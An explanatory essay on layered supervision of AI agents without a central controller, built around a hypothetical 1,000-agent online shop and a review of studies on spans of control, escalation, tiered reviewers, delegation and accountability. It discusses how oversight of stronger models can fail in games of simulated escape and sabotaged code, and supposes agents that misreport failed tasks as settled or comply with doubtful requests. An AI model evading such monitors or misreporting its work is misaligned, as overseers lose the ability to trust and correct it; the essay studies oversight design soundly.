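# Layered supervision of AI agents without a central controller

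## What layered supervision without a central controller means

Layered supervision without a central controller is a way of organizing many AI agents. An AI agent here is a program built around a language model that acts through tools, such as by looking things up in a database, sending messages or placing orders. Most agents in such a system do one narrow job each. Other agents, programs or people watch them and step in when something goes wrong, and these supervisors can have supervisors of their own. The top layer has several supervisors, none of which may give the others orders, and they have to settle their differences among themselves.

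Firms and armies have layers of supervision, and traders make deals every day without taking orders from one another. Software that has layered supervision but no central controller is much less familiar, and there seems to be no published study of the complete arrangement. The evidence comes from systems that share one or two of its features, so it matters which features those are. Researchers do not use the terms for these features consistently.

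### An online shop with 1,000 agents

A hypothetical online shop runs on 1,000 *task agents*, AI systems that each carry out one narrow kind of work by taking actions through tools. One reorders printer paper when stock runs low, another books parcels onto a courier's vans, and another answers questions about refunds. Every ten task agents report to a *supervisor*, which is an agent, program or person that watches other agents and may stop, correct or reassign their work. The shop therefore has 100 first-line supervisors. Every ten of these report to a second-line supervisor, so there are ten second-line supervisors, with no level above them.

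A *layer* is all the supervisors at the same distance from the task agents, so the shop has two layers of supervision, one of 100 supervisors and one of ten. The ten at the top are *peer supervisors*, meaning none may give orders to another. Each heads a branch of 100 task agents and ten first-line supervisors. One branch handles purchasing and another handles delivery, while the other eight handle work such as returns, pricing and customer service.

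Suppose a supplier offers purchasing 400 sets of garden furniture at a very good price, provided the shop takes them by Friday. The warehouse, which belongs to delivery, has room for only 150. If two first-line supervisors within purchasing had a dispute over the same budget, the second-line supervisor above them could settle it. But no supervisor has authority over both purchasing and delivery. The two branches can bargain, apply a rule about warehouse space that both accepted earlier, or pass the decision to a human (passing a decision to a higher layer, an arbitrator or a human is *escalation*). Most of what is distinctive about the design, and most of what could go wrong with it, arises in disputes between branches.

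### Supervising and orchestrating

An *orchestrator* is an agent that splits up a task and hands out the parts, while a supervisor watches the work. If the shop does buy the furniture, an orchestrator in the purchasing branch might assign one task agent to check the supplier, another to confirm the price and a third to place the order. A supervisor would compare the order with the spending limit and stop it if the sum were too high. One agent can do both jobs, and in published systems one often does.

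A clear example of supervising without orchestrating comes from ordinary software and predates language models. Erlang/OTP's *OTP Design Principles*, a guide to structuring programs in the programming language Erlang, divides a program into workers, which do the computing, and supervisors, which monitor the workers and can restart one that fails. Supervisors can also supervise other supervisors, forming a "supervision tree". A supervisor does not decide how to solve the problem at hand. The comparison with AI agents is limited because a crashed process is easy to spot, whereas a task agent that orders 400 sets of the wrong furniture has not crashed, and restarting it would not help.

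Guardrail agents play a similar role in language-model systems. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes them as agents that check the inputs and outputs of other agents against safety rules, access rights or legal requirements, and block or change whatever breaks them. Weber leaves them out of the classification of architectures because they contribute nothing to the task itself, and a designer can add them to any system without altering its structure, much as one adds logging.

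*Mozi* (2026), a system for drug discovery, is at the other extreme: one "Supervisor Agent" is both the central planner and the monitor of constraints. It draws up a short plan, delegates the steps to research or computation workers, checks the result after each step and replans if a step has failed. It checks results using a self-correction prompt, without a separate critic, so a blind spot in its planning can easily recur in its checking. (Fixed code limits what the workers can do by filtering the tools available to each of them.) A good result for this kind of "supervisor" might be due to better planning, better checking or both, and the label doesn't show which.

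### Three meanings of "no central control"

People who call a system decentralized can mean at least three things. They may mean that the agents have *no common superior*, so that no single decision-maker, or *central controller*, has authority over all of them while the system runs. They may mean that the agents have *no common plan*. For example, purchasing may work from its own forecast and delivery from its own timetable, while nothing coordinates the two. Or they may mean that there are *no common rules*, so that each branch sets its own spending limits, keeps its own records and decides for itself what an agent may do.

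By definition, the shop has no common superior. It may also lack a common plan, but the ten peers could agree on one, or the owners could give them a sales plan in January and then leave them alone. The shop can also have common rules. The owners might register every agent, keep one log of all orders, cap each agent's spending and hold a switch that stops the whole shop. Common rules, registration, records or stopping powers held by one body are forms of *central governance*, and a system can have a great deal of it without a central controller.

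Whether owners act as a central controller depends on who settles the ordinary business between the peers, and the boundary is not perfectly sharp. Owners who used the stop switch every afternoon to decide whether purchasing or delivery got its way would in effect be a central controller. Using the switch twice a year, when agents start shipping empty boxes, counts as governance.

A system with layers of supervision can still have a central controller. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, describes a tree in which manager agents oversee groups of workers, and classes it as centralized coordination because a single orchestrator sits at the root. A system in which agents bid for tasks can also be centralized. Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, counts the contract net protocol, a bidding scheme from 1980, as a classic pattern of centralized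 control because one manager announces each task and picks the winning bid.

Moore puts authority, the flow of information and the assignment of tasks on separate axes, while granting that they are not fully independent. The separation is useful because agents with no leader can still receive a common picture of the world by broadcast, and agents under a strict leader can still talk to each other. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating engineering work, combines quite strong common rules with no single agent in charge. Its agents read a shared blackboard, activate themselves when something on it is relevant to them and form a temporary coalition for the task, so the system's abilities come from "their composition, not from a single controller". They share one internal language with defined inputs and outputs, and constraint violations, safety checks and required handoffs go through fixed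 channels between peers. The design is relevant to how the top of the shop might exchange information, but gives little guidance on what the ten peers should do when their aims conflict.

Many systems mix central and peer control, but usually in the reverse of the shop's arrangement, which has strict lines of authority inside each branch and none between branches. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) sorts language-model systems into centralized, decentralized and hybrid ones, using "hybrid" to mean free collaboration inside a team with central coordination across the whole system. A favourable result for the usual hybrid is therefore no evidence that the top of the shop would work, because the usual hybrid has a coordinator where the shop has none.

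According to Weber, centrally controlled architectures dominated in practice in 2025, although blackboards, voting or auctions can hold a system together without central control. The supporting figures come from published case studies on one software platform, which may not be typical of other platforms.

### A payments system with one agent at the top

*A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026), from Singapore Management University and Mastercard, describes a system that at first sight resembles the shop. It has nine agents on four levels. At the top, one Conversational Payment Agent receives every request from outside and writes every reply. Below it are two agents titled "Supervisor", one for card matters and one for payments. Three routing agents then decide whether to start one of three jobs (registering a card, listing saved cards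 or making a payment), and three summary agents report the outcome back up the same path.

The two Supervisors mostly orchestrate, despite their title. Each passes a request to the right job, returns the result to the top agent and can reject requests that don't belong. Ordinary code at lower levels does much of the checking. When a customer has to supply a card number, the job pauses and a program tests the 16 digits with a checksum. If the test fails, the job halts. A number that passes goes into a stored variable, so no language model has to reproduce it and possibly get it wrong.

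Chua and colleagues tested eleven language models on 1,000 requests: 250 for each of the three jobs, and 250 unrelated to payments, such as a request for a joke. Simulated functions stood in for the real payment network. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in every role, the system handled at least 99.6% of the requests in each category correctly, and with the best openly available model, Qwen2.5:32b, at least 95.6%. Weak models did poorly. The smaller of two Llama models completed between 4% and 10.4% of the real jobs, because requests got stuck at the top agent or at a Supervisor and never reached the code that carries them out. Every request has to pass through the top agent, so if that agent misreads a request, the request fails.

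One result is weak evidence that having layers helps. The larger Llama model, acting as the top agent, often passed irrelevant requests down to a Supervisor when it should have rejected them immediately. Even so, 98.8% of the irrelevant requests started no payment job, so something lower down must have rejected them. The evidence is weak because the same model completed only 26% of the genuine payments, and a system that often fails to start jobs will appear good at rejecting irrelevant requests. The experiment also had no version without a top agent for comparison, and Chua and colleagues leave the comparison of architectures to future work.

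If the shop had this structure, another agent would supervise purchasing and delivery. Purchasing would report the garden furniture offer, delivery would report the space, and the top agent would decide. This is simpler, and there is little reason to use anything else for a system with three possible jobs. But with 1,000 task agents and ten branches, the top agent would have to understand all of them well enough to settle conflicts between them, and the whole system would depend on it.

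### From factory control to agents made of agents

Engineers faced these choices in factories long before language models could use tools. Their standard solution was hierarchical control, in which commands pass down a tree of controllers and measurements pass back up. Each layer usually plans further ahead than the layer below it.

Leitão and Restivo compare this with its alternatives in *A Layered Approach to Distributed Manufacturing*. In a centralized architecture, a single node makes every decision, which is good for optimization, but the system slows as it grows and copes badly when the node breaks down. A hierarchical architecture spreads decisions over a pyramid of masters and slaves. It is efficient and predictable, but its performance drops sharply when something unexpected happens. A modified hierarchical architecture keeps the pyramid but lets modules on the same level exchange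 information, which helps it handle disturbances. They describe a controller of this type for a manufacturing cell in Porto with a milling machine, a turning machine and a robot.

A heterarchical architecture has no fixed chain of command. Its modules cooperate as equals and handle disturbances well, but each decides without a view of the whole system, so the overall result tends to be further from optimal. Leitão and Restivo add that this type of control needs negotiation protocols.

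In their terms, the shop is a pyramid inside each branch and a heterarchy among the ten peers. Their assessment may not carry over to language-model agents. If it does, each branch would probably be orderly, but the shop as a whole would probably miss some good opportunities. For instance, it might turn down the furniture even though renting a shed would have solved the problem.

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* divides the labour for a different reason. Drexler had long doubted the picture, common in AI safety research, of advanced AI as one powerful agent that forms its own goals, plans in private and carries out its plans itself. According to Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), he foresaw before ChatGPT that powerful AI would first arrive as a collection of interacting services. In the open agency model, humans state a goal as a prompt and several generative models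 propose plans for reaching it. Other systems criticize and compare the plans to help select one. Task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors follow the results and prompt revisions.

To restock the shop for the winter, several models could each draft a purchasing plan, critics could compare the drafts on cost and risk, buying agents could place the orders in stages, and monitors could check deliveries against the plan. Drexler cares more about keeping these roles separate than about giving each one its own machine. He stresses that the framework describes "roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles", and the same large model could in principle fill all of them. He opposes merging planning, deciding, doing and auditing into a single opaque process. That is a good reason to keep supervision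 separate from orchestration, and on this point Mozi, whose planner checks itself, is close to the opposite of what he recommends. His readers' objections included that such an agency might be too slow.

The open agency model separates functions but leaves open how many levels there should be. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency*, a post written as a conversation with the AI model Claude, is about levels. Kulveit observes that agents often consist of other agents, as corporations consist of departments and states of citizens. He calls the larger agent a superagent and its parts subagents, and he is interested in cases where it is useful to treat both levels as agents. He borrows his test of usefulness from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and counts a collective as an agent if ascribing goals and beliefs to it helps predict what it will do. He admits that he has no satisfactory account of what distinguishes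 a real superagent from a mere crowd.

The shop's purchasing branch has 111 members and is headed by a supervisor whose instructions state the branch's purpose. The shop as a whole has no such supervisor. Whether it behaves as if it had a goal of its own depends on how the ten peers work together. If they work together badly, the shop could perform poorly even if every branch is competent.

Kulveit claims that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, lacks a good mathematical theory of such structures. He would like one that does for them what game theory did for conflict and cooperation, which people had previously understood only informally. He wants the theory to allow different beliefs at different levels, and goals that one level has about another, such as a corporation's interest in its employees' loyalty. Most ambitiously, he wants it to express what it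 would mean for a superagent to be kind to its subagents. A paper in the listings of MATS, a research and education programme, gives a mathematical account of how subagents combine into a coherent larger entity, but it applies the account to personas inside a language model rather than to tasks such as purchasing and delivery.

Neither Drexler nor Kulveit specifies how supervisors should bargain. A monitor of the kind Drexler describes could point out that 400 sets of furniture will not fit in a space for 150, and a theory of the kind Kulveit hopes for might let us determine when ten branches amount to one shop. But purchasing and delivery would still need to know what offers they can make each other, what makes a promise binding, and what happens if they have not agreed by Friday.

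## How many layers, and how many agents under each supervisor

The number of agents directly under one supervisor is its *span of control*. The shop has ten peers at the top because each of its supervisors has a span of ten. With a span of 100, ten supervisors in a single layer would be enough for the 1,000 task agents. With a span of five, the shop would need 200 first-line supervisors, 40 above them and eight above those. If one supervisor could manage all 1,000 task agents, there would be no branches, and purchasing would have nobody to bargain with. The span and the number of task agents roughly determine the number of layers.

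### Why one supervisor is not enough

Time is the obvious limit on how many agents one supervisor can oversee. Suppose each task agent takes 60 actions an hour, or 60,000 across the shop, and a person can properly judge 30 an hour. That person could judge only one action in 2,000. A program can read actions much faster, but it still needs enough information about couriers, refunds and paper stocks to tell a bad action from one that is merely unusual.

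A more general argument comes from the *law of requisite variety*, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s: a regulator can keep something within bounds only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances it faces. A supervisor that can only approve or stop orders can deal with an order that is too large. It can't do much about a bankrupt supplier, because the shop needs another supplier and stopping the order leaves it without paper.

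*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) turns the law into a condition for companies that run AI agents. Human capacity times engineered gain must be at least as large as the variety of the agents' behaviour, even at the busiest moment. *Gain* covers anything that lets people supervise more with the same attention, such as automatic sorting of alerts, summaries, AI supervisors, and rules that send only exceptions to a person. It proposes that companies calculate both sides of this condition for every team and hold back any deployment that fails it.

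The inequality is hard for an engineer to check because it comes without units for variety or for human capacity. A count of variety should include only differences that call for different responses from a supervisor. Counting all the different things the agents do would give a far larger number, since a thousand ways of wording a refund email need only one response, or none. But nobody has a complete list of the differences that matter before things go wrong.

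Telukunta and colleagues also give a version in terms of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. It requires the entropy of the oversight system to be at least the entropy of the agents' behaviour minus the uncertainty about that behaviour that remains once one knows what the oversight system did. On the standard definitions, this condition can't fail, because that difference is the information the two share, and two things can't share more information than either contains. Even a supervisor that did nothing would meet it. The condition could fail if one replaced the remaining uncertainty with the amount of unregulated behaviour that the owners will tolerate, but then somebody would have to measure that amount.

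A company can measure cruder things, such as how many cases reach a person each hour, how long each one takes and how often the person gets it wrong. The person who can judge 30 actions an hour will keep up only if the layers below settle 99.95% of the shop's actions without help. This condition covers only workload, so it is weaker than Ashby's law, but it can be tested.

The burden can also grow faster than the number of agents, because agents affect one another. Telukunta and colleagues point out that possible interactions grow roughly with the square of the number of agents, so a company that makes agents very easy to deploy also makes them harder to oversee. 1,000 agents form 499,500 possible pairs. If the shop has ten branches of 100, then 49,500 of these pairs are within a branch and share at least one supervisor, while the other 450,000 share none. Most of those 450,000 pairs will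 never interact, but the furniture offer shows that some will.

Telukunta and colleagues' remedy for an overloaded centre resembles the shop's arrangement. Under *federated supervision*, each team runs the full cycle of oversight for the agents it owns, within limits the company sets for all teams. The idea comes from the management theorist Stafford Beer, who held that every working unit should contain a small copy of the whole regulatory structure. They also borrow Beer's channel for severe alarms, which goes straight to an accountable executive because bad news tends to get milder as it moves up through the layers. The shop's owners could have such a channel if they kept someone available to receive the alarms.

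None of the paper's three empirical studies compares federated with central supervision. One found that 82% of documented agent failures involved several "layers", but here "layers" means scales of analysis, from the single agent to the whole fleet, so the figure is not evidence for or against putting supervisors above supervisors.

### One person and 100 robots

The most direct evidence on whether one supervisor can oversee a very large number of agents comes from robots. In November 2021, DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a field exercise at an army site built for urban training. One person at a time, wearing a virtual-reality headset, commanded a swarm of ground robots and drones. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

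They estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from wearable sensors and a noise meter, and counted anything above a fixed threshold as overload. The commander was over the threshold in 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates, or about half an hour out of 17 hours if each estimate covers five seconds. The commanders crossed the threshold often, but "just for a few minutes at a time", as Adams said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, and they still completed their missions.

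But nobody was following 100 robots one by one. When the commander ordered a search of a building, a program called the dispatcher would pick suitable robots nearby. The robots found their own routes, and drones with low batteries could swap places with fresh ones. Much of each mission came from a plan the team had prepared beforehand, which the commander released phase by phase. In the CASE framework's terms, the software supplied a very large gain. The commander was also orchestrating as much as supervising, and the relevant span was probably the number of groups at work.

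The study had only two commanders, both developers of the system who used its interface for several hours a week. Adams and colleagues took the workload algorithm from an earlier experiment on supervising a simulated aircraft. They modelled the visual part of the workload instead of measuring it, which is a weakness when the commander is wearing a headset. A low workload can also accompany poor supervision, because a commander who doesn't notice a problem does no work on it.

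Language-model agents may well be harder to supervise than these robots. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that when opaque agents adapt and delegate to one another, the operator has more to watch, understands it less and has less time to intervene. They reviewed 240 testing practices but left open how to test whether people can supervise such systems, partly because this requires experiments with human subjects. A span of ten in the shop is therefore still a guess.

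### What each handover costs

If each supervisor can oversee only a few agents, a large system needs layers, but layers weaken control. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson used a simple model of this *control loss* to explain why firms don't grow without limit. In his model, each time an instruction is handed down, subordinates carry out only part of what their superior intended.

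Suppose each supervisor has *s* subordinates, a share *a* of the top's intent survives each handover, and there are *k* handovers between the top and the workers at the bottom, who do all the productive work. The firm then has *s*ᵏ workers, but they do only as much useful work as (*a* × *s*)ᵏ workers would if they followed the top's intent perfectly.

In the shop, an instruction from a second-line supervisor reaches a task agent in two handovers. If each handover keeps 95% of the intent, 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, survives. If there were one supervisor above them all, its instructions would take three handovers, and about 86% would survive. The table shows the effect of different spans for 1,000 task agents.

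| Agents under each supervisor | Supervisors in each layer, from the bottom | Supervisors in all | Handovers from top to task agent | Intent that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 100, 10 | 110 | 2 | 90% |
| 10, with a common top | 100, 10, 1 | 111 | 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 200, 40, 8 | 248 | 3 | 86% |

In Williamson's firm, an extra layer with a span of ten brings in ten times as many workers and 9.5 times as much useful work. It also adds managers to pay, so at some point growth stops being worthwhile. Adding a 111th supervisor to the shop brings in no new task agents and, by the same arithmetic, loses the work of about 45 existing ones. The new supervisor is therefore worth adding only if it makes up for that loss by settling disputes between branches, a benefit the model leaves out.

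A common top lowers the share of intent that gets through from 90% to 86%. The shop could easily still be better off, because a common top replaces ten different intentions, some of which may conflict, with a single intention.

The 95% figure is invented, and real losses will vary from step to step. Software can copy an instruction perfectly, which is why the payments system of Chua and colleagues kept card numbers in a stored variable. Losses arise where an agent interprets or summarizes. If a first-line supervisor in delivery reports that "space is tight", nobody above it can recover the figure of 150 sets. A supervisor can also repair a loss by comparing an order with the original instruction, which Williamson's simple multiplication doesn't account for.

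A common top makes little difference to how much of a message survives between branches. A message from a buying agent to a van-booking agent takes five handovers if it passes between the two peers and six if it goes through a common top. If each handover preserves 95% of the content, 77% survives five handovers and 74% survives six. Most of the loss comes from going up one branch and down the other, which happens on both routes.

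### Passing up only the rare cases

In Williamson's model every instruction passes through every layer. Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) instead treats layers as a way to handle problems that workers can't solve. Workers run into both common and rare problems. Training everyone to solve all of them would be expensive for a firm, and so would having workers ask an expert every time. It costs less for workers to learn the common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who pass on whatever they can't solve.

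With suitable numbers, this reproduces the shop's structure. Suppose task agents settle 90% of their cases, each layer of supervisors settles 90% of what reaches it, and a case takes a supervisor as long as it takes a task agent. Of every 1,000 cases, 100 reach the first line of supervisors and ten reach the second, so 1,000 task agents need 100 first-line supervisors and ten second-line ones. The second line leaves one case in 1,000 unsettled. A firm with a common top would send that case there, but in the shop the peers have to deal with it themselves.

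The right number of agents per supervisor therefore depends on how many cases the agents pass up and how long a supervisor spends on each. If supervisors needed a tenth of the time per case, ten of them could serve all 1,000 task agents. If task agents passed up 20% of their cases instead of 10%, each first-line supervisor would get twice as much work as it could handle. Either a queue would build up or the supervisors would start approving cases without checking them properly.

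The model rests on the assumption that workers know when they have failed to solve a problem, which is doubtful for language models. A mechanic can see that a machine still doesn't run, but a task agent that books a van of the wrong size may treat the case as settled and report nothing to its supervisor.

Alternatively, a fixed rule can determine when a supervisor checks on its agents. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes SupervisorAgent, a language-model supervisor that developers can add to an existing team of agents. A simple filter that doesn't use a language model calls the supervisor when a tool or piece of code produces an error, when an agent keeps repeating itself, or when a tool returns far too much text. The supervisor can let the agent carry on, give it a hint, replace the text with a cleaned-up version, or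 start a separate check. In one example, it told an agent to stop paging through a blog and use a search tool instead.

The main test used GAIA, a benchmark of general problem-solving tasks, and a team of agents running on GPT-4.1. With the supervisor, the team used 29.68% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and solved the same share of tasks at the first attempt, 50.91%. It did somewhat better on the hardest tasks (26.92% against 19.23%) and slightly worse on medium-difficulty ones. AWorld, another system in the comparison, solved 60% with about a third as many tokens as the supervised team, so part of the reduction probably reflects how wasteful the original team was.

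A supervisor can evidently be worth its cost without reading everything. But the experiment measured only cost and success, not safety. The filter reacts only to visible signs of trouble, so, like an Erlang supervisor, it would miss an order for the wrong furniture.

### Three tiers of medical reviewers

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing layers for safety. Its system reviews medical questions where a bad answer could be dangerous. One agent decides which kinds of expertise a case needs, and another assigns the experts to three tiers, with at most three agents in the first, two in the second and one in the third. The experts are language models told to act as, say, a nurse or a cardiologist. Each gives a risk level, a confidence score, its reasons and a recommendation on whether to escalate. If any agent in a tier recommends escalation, the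 case can go to the next tier, which may refuse it. A final agent reads everything and makes the decision.

With Google's Gemini-2.5 Pro in all roles, the system beat ten alternatives on all five safety benchmarks. It responded appropriately to 64.6% of tricky medical prompts, against 60.6% for the runner-up, and scored 62.0% against 57.1% on the ethics of triage (deciding which patients to treat first). Its leads on the other three benchmarks were about a point or less, and on four of the five the stated margins of error overlap with the runner-up's. Results with other models were more mixed. With OpenAI's o3, a single model acting out all three tiers did better than the system on a medical ethics benchmark, scoring 4.98 against 4.89 on a five-point scale.

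Kim and colleagues then removed one tier at a time. Safety fell most without the first tier, noticeably without the second and least without the third. They conclude that the first tier is a vital filter. It may be, but it also has three of the six agents, so removing it takes away half the system, and the effects rank in the same order as the tiers' sizes. The paper also says that lower scores on this benchmark are safer, yet treats higher scores as better. Presumably they inverted the scale, but if they didn't, the conclusion would be reversed.

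Putting all the agents in a single tier did worse than spreading them over three, by over 3.2% according to the paper, and putting them all in the third tier was worst. In another test, which used models of different ability, the system with the strongest model at the bottom and the weakest at the top was almost as safe as one with the strongest model in every tier. It was less safe when the weakest model was at the bottom.

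This runs against Garicano's arrangement, in which the people who can solve the hardest problems sit above the others. I think the difference is that workers in his model learn that a problem is hard when they fail to solve it, whereas a weak first tier may mistake a dangerous medical question for a harmless one and never pass it up to the expert. For the shop, this suggests spending more on better first-line supervisors than on better second-line ones, though the evidence comes from only one system and one kind of task.

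In a separate small test, discussion between agents in the same tier raised the score slightly, by about as much as discussion between neighbouring tiers. The score was 4.81 without discussion, 4.89 with discussion between neighbouring tiers, 4.91 with discussion within tiers and 4.93 with both.

The system sent cases to a human more often when its agents were confident, mostly because they were confident that the risk was high. Six doctors judged how it handled 20 triage cases. They agreed moderately well on whether it had needed a human, but not at all on whether it had dealt with the safety risks. Such disagreement makes it hard to tell how much a layer adds to safety.

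All of this concerns what happens within a branch. The agents review answers to questions and place no orders. One agent makes the final decision, so the system has a common top.

### Chains in which every step must work

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies a different kind of layering, in which a trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If this works, people can trust the stronger model and have it oversee one that is stronger still. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps creates more places to fail, but it also makes each step easier, because the gap between overseer and overseen is smaller.

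They express ability in Elo points, the rating system from chess, in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about 10 games out of 11. If a target model is 500 points more able than the overseer in general, but has only a 300-point advantage in the contest between hiding something and detecting it, their formulas give a 15% chance of success with one step, 18% with two and 16% with three. More steps would help if detection were easier still. If hiding were easier than detecting for two equally able models, a single step would be best.

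To get realistic numbers, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games. For a target 400 points above the first overseer, and with the best number of steps, the estimated chances of successful oversight were 9.4% in a simulated escape, 10.0% in a search for sabotaged code, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in a debate before a judge. Even the debate figure is poor, because a judge who guesses is right about 50% of the time. The experiments tested only single steps, and the researchers calculated the results for chains by assuming that the steps don't influence one another.

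These figures don't predict how the shop would do, because its supervisors might run on the same model as its task agents, and then there may be no gap in ability. The figures are relevant if the owners plan to trust first-line supervisors because second-line supervisors have vetted them, and to trust the second line because a human has vetted it.

### When another layer makes the shop safer

Adding layers can lower or raise reliability. When every layer must do its step correctly, the success rates multiply, so three layers that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. When any one reviewer can stop a bad order, the miss rates multiply instead. If each reviewer misses one bad order in ten, one reviewer lets through 10 in 100, two who both check every order let through 1 in 100, and three let through 1 in 1,000. The reviewers' mistakes must be independent for this to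 hold, and copies of the same model may miss the same orders.

It also needs reviewers who see every order, and second-line supervisors usually don't. If the first line escalates only the orders that worry it, the ten bad orders it missed never reach the second line. Checking a random fifth of the approved orders would catch about two of the ten. A second line that sees only escalated orders mainly improves the decisions on those, for example by releasing good orders that the first line stopped by mistake.

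A higher layer is most useful when it can combine information that no single supervisor below has in full. Telukunta and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which one agent mistakes a harmless login for a break-in and writes this into a shared record. Other agents act on it, and the human staff receive thousands of alerts, each plausible by itself. In the shop, a wrong stock figure might lead 50 buying agents to reorder the same chairs. Each first-line supervisor sees a few reasonable orders, while the head of purchasing could see that the shop is about to own far too many chairs. But the supervisors have to report the quantities. If they report only that ordering is going normally, the head of purchasing will know less than they do. And if the mistake shows up only when someone compares purchasing with delivery, no layer in the shop has both sets of figures.

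Delay can cancel all of this. If the furniture offer arrives on Wednesday and each layer takes a day to consider it, the second line decides on Friday, just in time, but a common top decides on Saturday, which is too late. Reviewing an action that nobody can undo, such as a payment, can at best help with the next one.

An extra layer can even make things worse. In the earlier example, the first line stops 90 of 100 bad orders. If it has to refer each stop to a second line that wrongly releases one in ten, nine more bad orders go out, making 19 instead of the ten that a single layer would let through. The owners could avoid this by allowing any supervisor to stop an order and requiring two to release it. That would let fewer bad orders out but hold up more good ones.

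## Who may do what, and who answers for it

Suppose the shop has taken the furniture offer, and 400 sets have arrived at a warehouse with room for 150. The head of purchasing wanted the deal and told a first-line supervisor to arrange it. The supervisor gave the job to a buying agent, which placed the order. If the owners ask who was responsible, they could get several correct answers, because "responsible" has several meanings.

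### Five things people call responsibility

The *task* is the work itself, in this case ordering the furniture. *Authority* is permission to do it, including to spend the shop's money. The *duty to see it done* falls on anyone who has to make sure the work happens, whether or not they do it themselves. *Accountability* is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. *Causal contribution* is the difference someone's actions made to the outcome.

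When the head of purchasing delegated the job, the buying agent received the whole task and part of the authority. The duty to see it done was shared among the buying agent, who had to place the order, the supervisor, who had to check it, and the head of purchasing, who still had to see that the branch bought sensibly. The head's accountability to the owners did not change. Nobody can delegate causal contribution, since it depends only on what each of them did.

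Any of the five can exist without the others. A counting agent in delivery that reported room for 500 sets would have helped cause the overflow, even though it had no authority to buy. A returns agent might have authority to cancel orders even though nobody has assigned it to look for bad ones.

*Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, also separates authority from capability, the technical means to act. A clerk who knows a safe's combination usually understands that this is not permission to open it. But software will act to the limits of its capability unless someone has built in a control, so a limit on authority written only in a policy document may have no effect.

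A duty without matching authority is especially awkward. The owners might tell the head of delivery to keep the warehouse from overflowing, but give it no power to stop purchasing's orders. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human supervisors who are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so create an illusion of control.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) also argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that an actor is accountable only if some forum can question it, judge it and demand a correction or another consequence. A log gives that forum evidence but can't replace it. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems and found that 37 clearly described a record of what the agent did. Only six were clear about where someone could stop the agent, four about an independent check, two about repairing damage and one about how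 an affected person could object. These counts show what gets published rather than how common the controls are, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail and builders may have controls that they don't write about.

A program acting as supervisor can explain a decision, more or less faithfully, but it can't lose wages or pay a fine. Calling the head of purchasing "accountable" therefore means the owners will investigate it first and may replace or restrict it. The owners still bear the cost of the 250 surplus sets.

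### Deciding how much to hand over

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose rules for delegating tasks and authority in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). They define delegation as dividing up a task and also settling who gets which authority and responsibility, who is accountable, and why the parties should trust each other. The paper reports no experiments, so it can't show how well the rules work.

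They list eleven properties of a task that affect how to delegate it: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, subjectivity, and how much sensitive context the agent needs. Criticality (how bad a failure would be), verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and reversibility (whether someone can undo it) probably matter most in deciding how much freedom an agent should have. For the shop, these properties might lead to the arrangements in this table.

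| Task | If it goes wrong | Checking it | Undoing it | Suitable freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder printer paper | Minor | Easy | Easy | Standing permission |
| Draft a reply about a refund | Minor | Fairly easy | Easy until someone sends it | Free to draft, with spot checks |
| Write a slogan for the shop | Minor | Hard, a matter of taste | Easy until publication | Several drafts, and a human picks |
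| Order 400 sets of furniture | Serious | Easy with the right figures | Needs the supplier's consent | Permission for this order only, after approval |

Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent take on a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator should keep splitting the task until every part can be verified with the checks available. They call this *contract-first decomposition*. "Get us a good deal on furniture" might become "obtain three quotes", "confirm that the free space exceeds the size of the order" and "order at or below the lowest quote". However, every part can pass its check even if the whole order is a mistake, for example if nobody buys garden furniture in October. Delegators can skip the procedure for small, safe and predictable tasks, because negotiating and verifying them would cost more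 than the tasks are worth.

An *authority gradient*, a term from aviation, is a gap in rank, ability or experience wide enough to obstruct communication. The senior party may assume too much and explain too little, and the junior party may keep quiet about a problem. Language models tend to agree with whoever instructs them, so a buying agent that noticed there was too little space for the furniture might well order it anyway. Tomašev and colleagues use the term for this problem but, oddly, also recommend *steeper* authority gradients for tasks that nobody can undo. There they presumably mean stricter approval, which needn't discourage objections.

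The *zone of indifference* is the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking about them. Safety training and standing instructions set its limits in today's models, which generally comply with any request that doesn't plainly break a rule. This compliance becomes more dangerous as requests pass through more agents, since each may forward a slightly wrong request without questioning it. The proposed remedy is for agents to notice when a request is permissible but doubtful, and then challenge it or ask a human.

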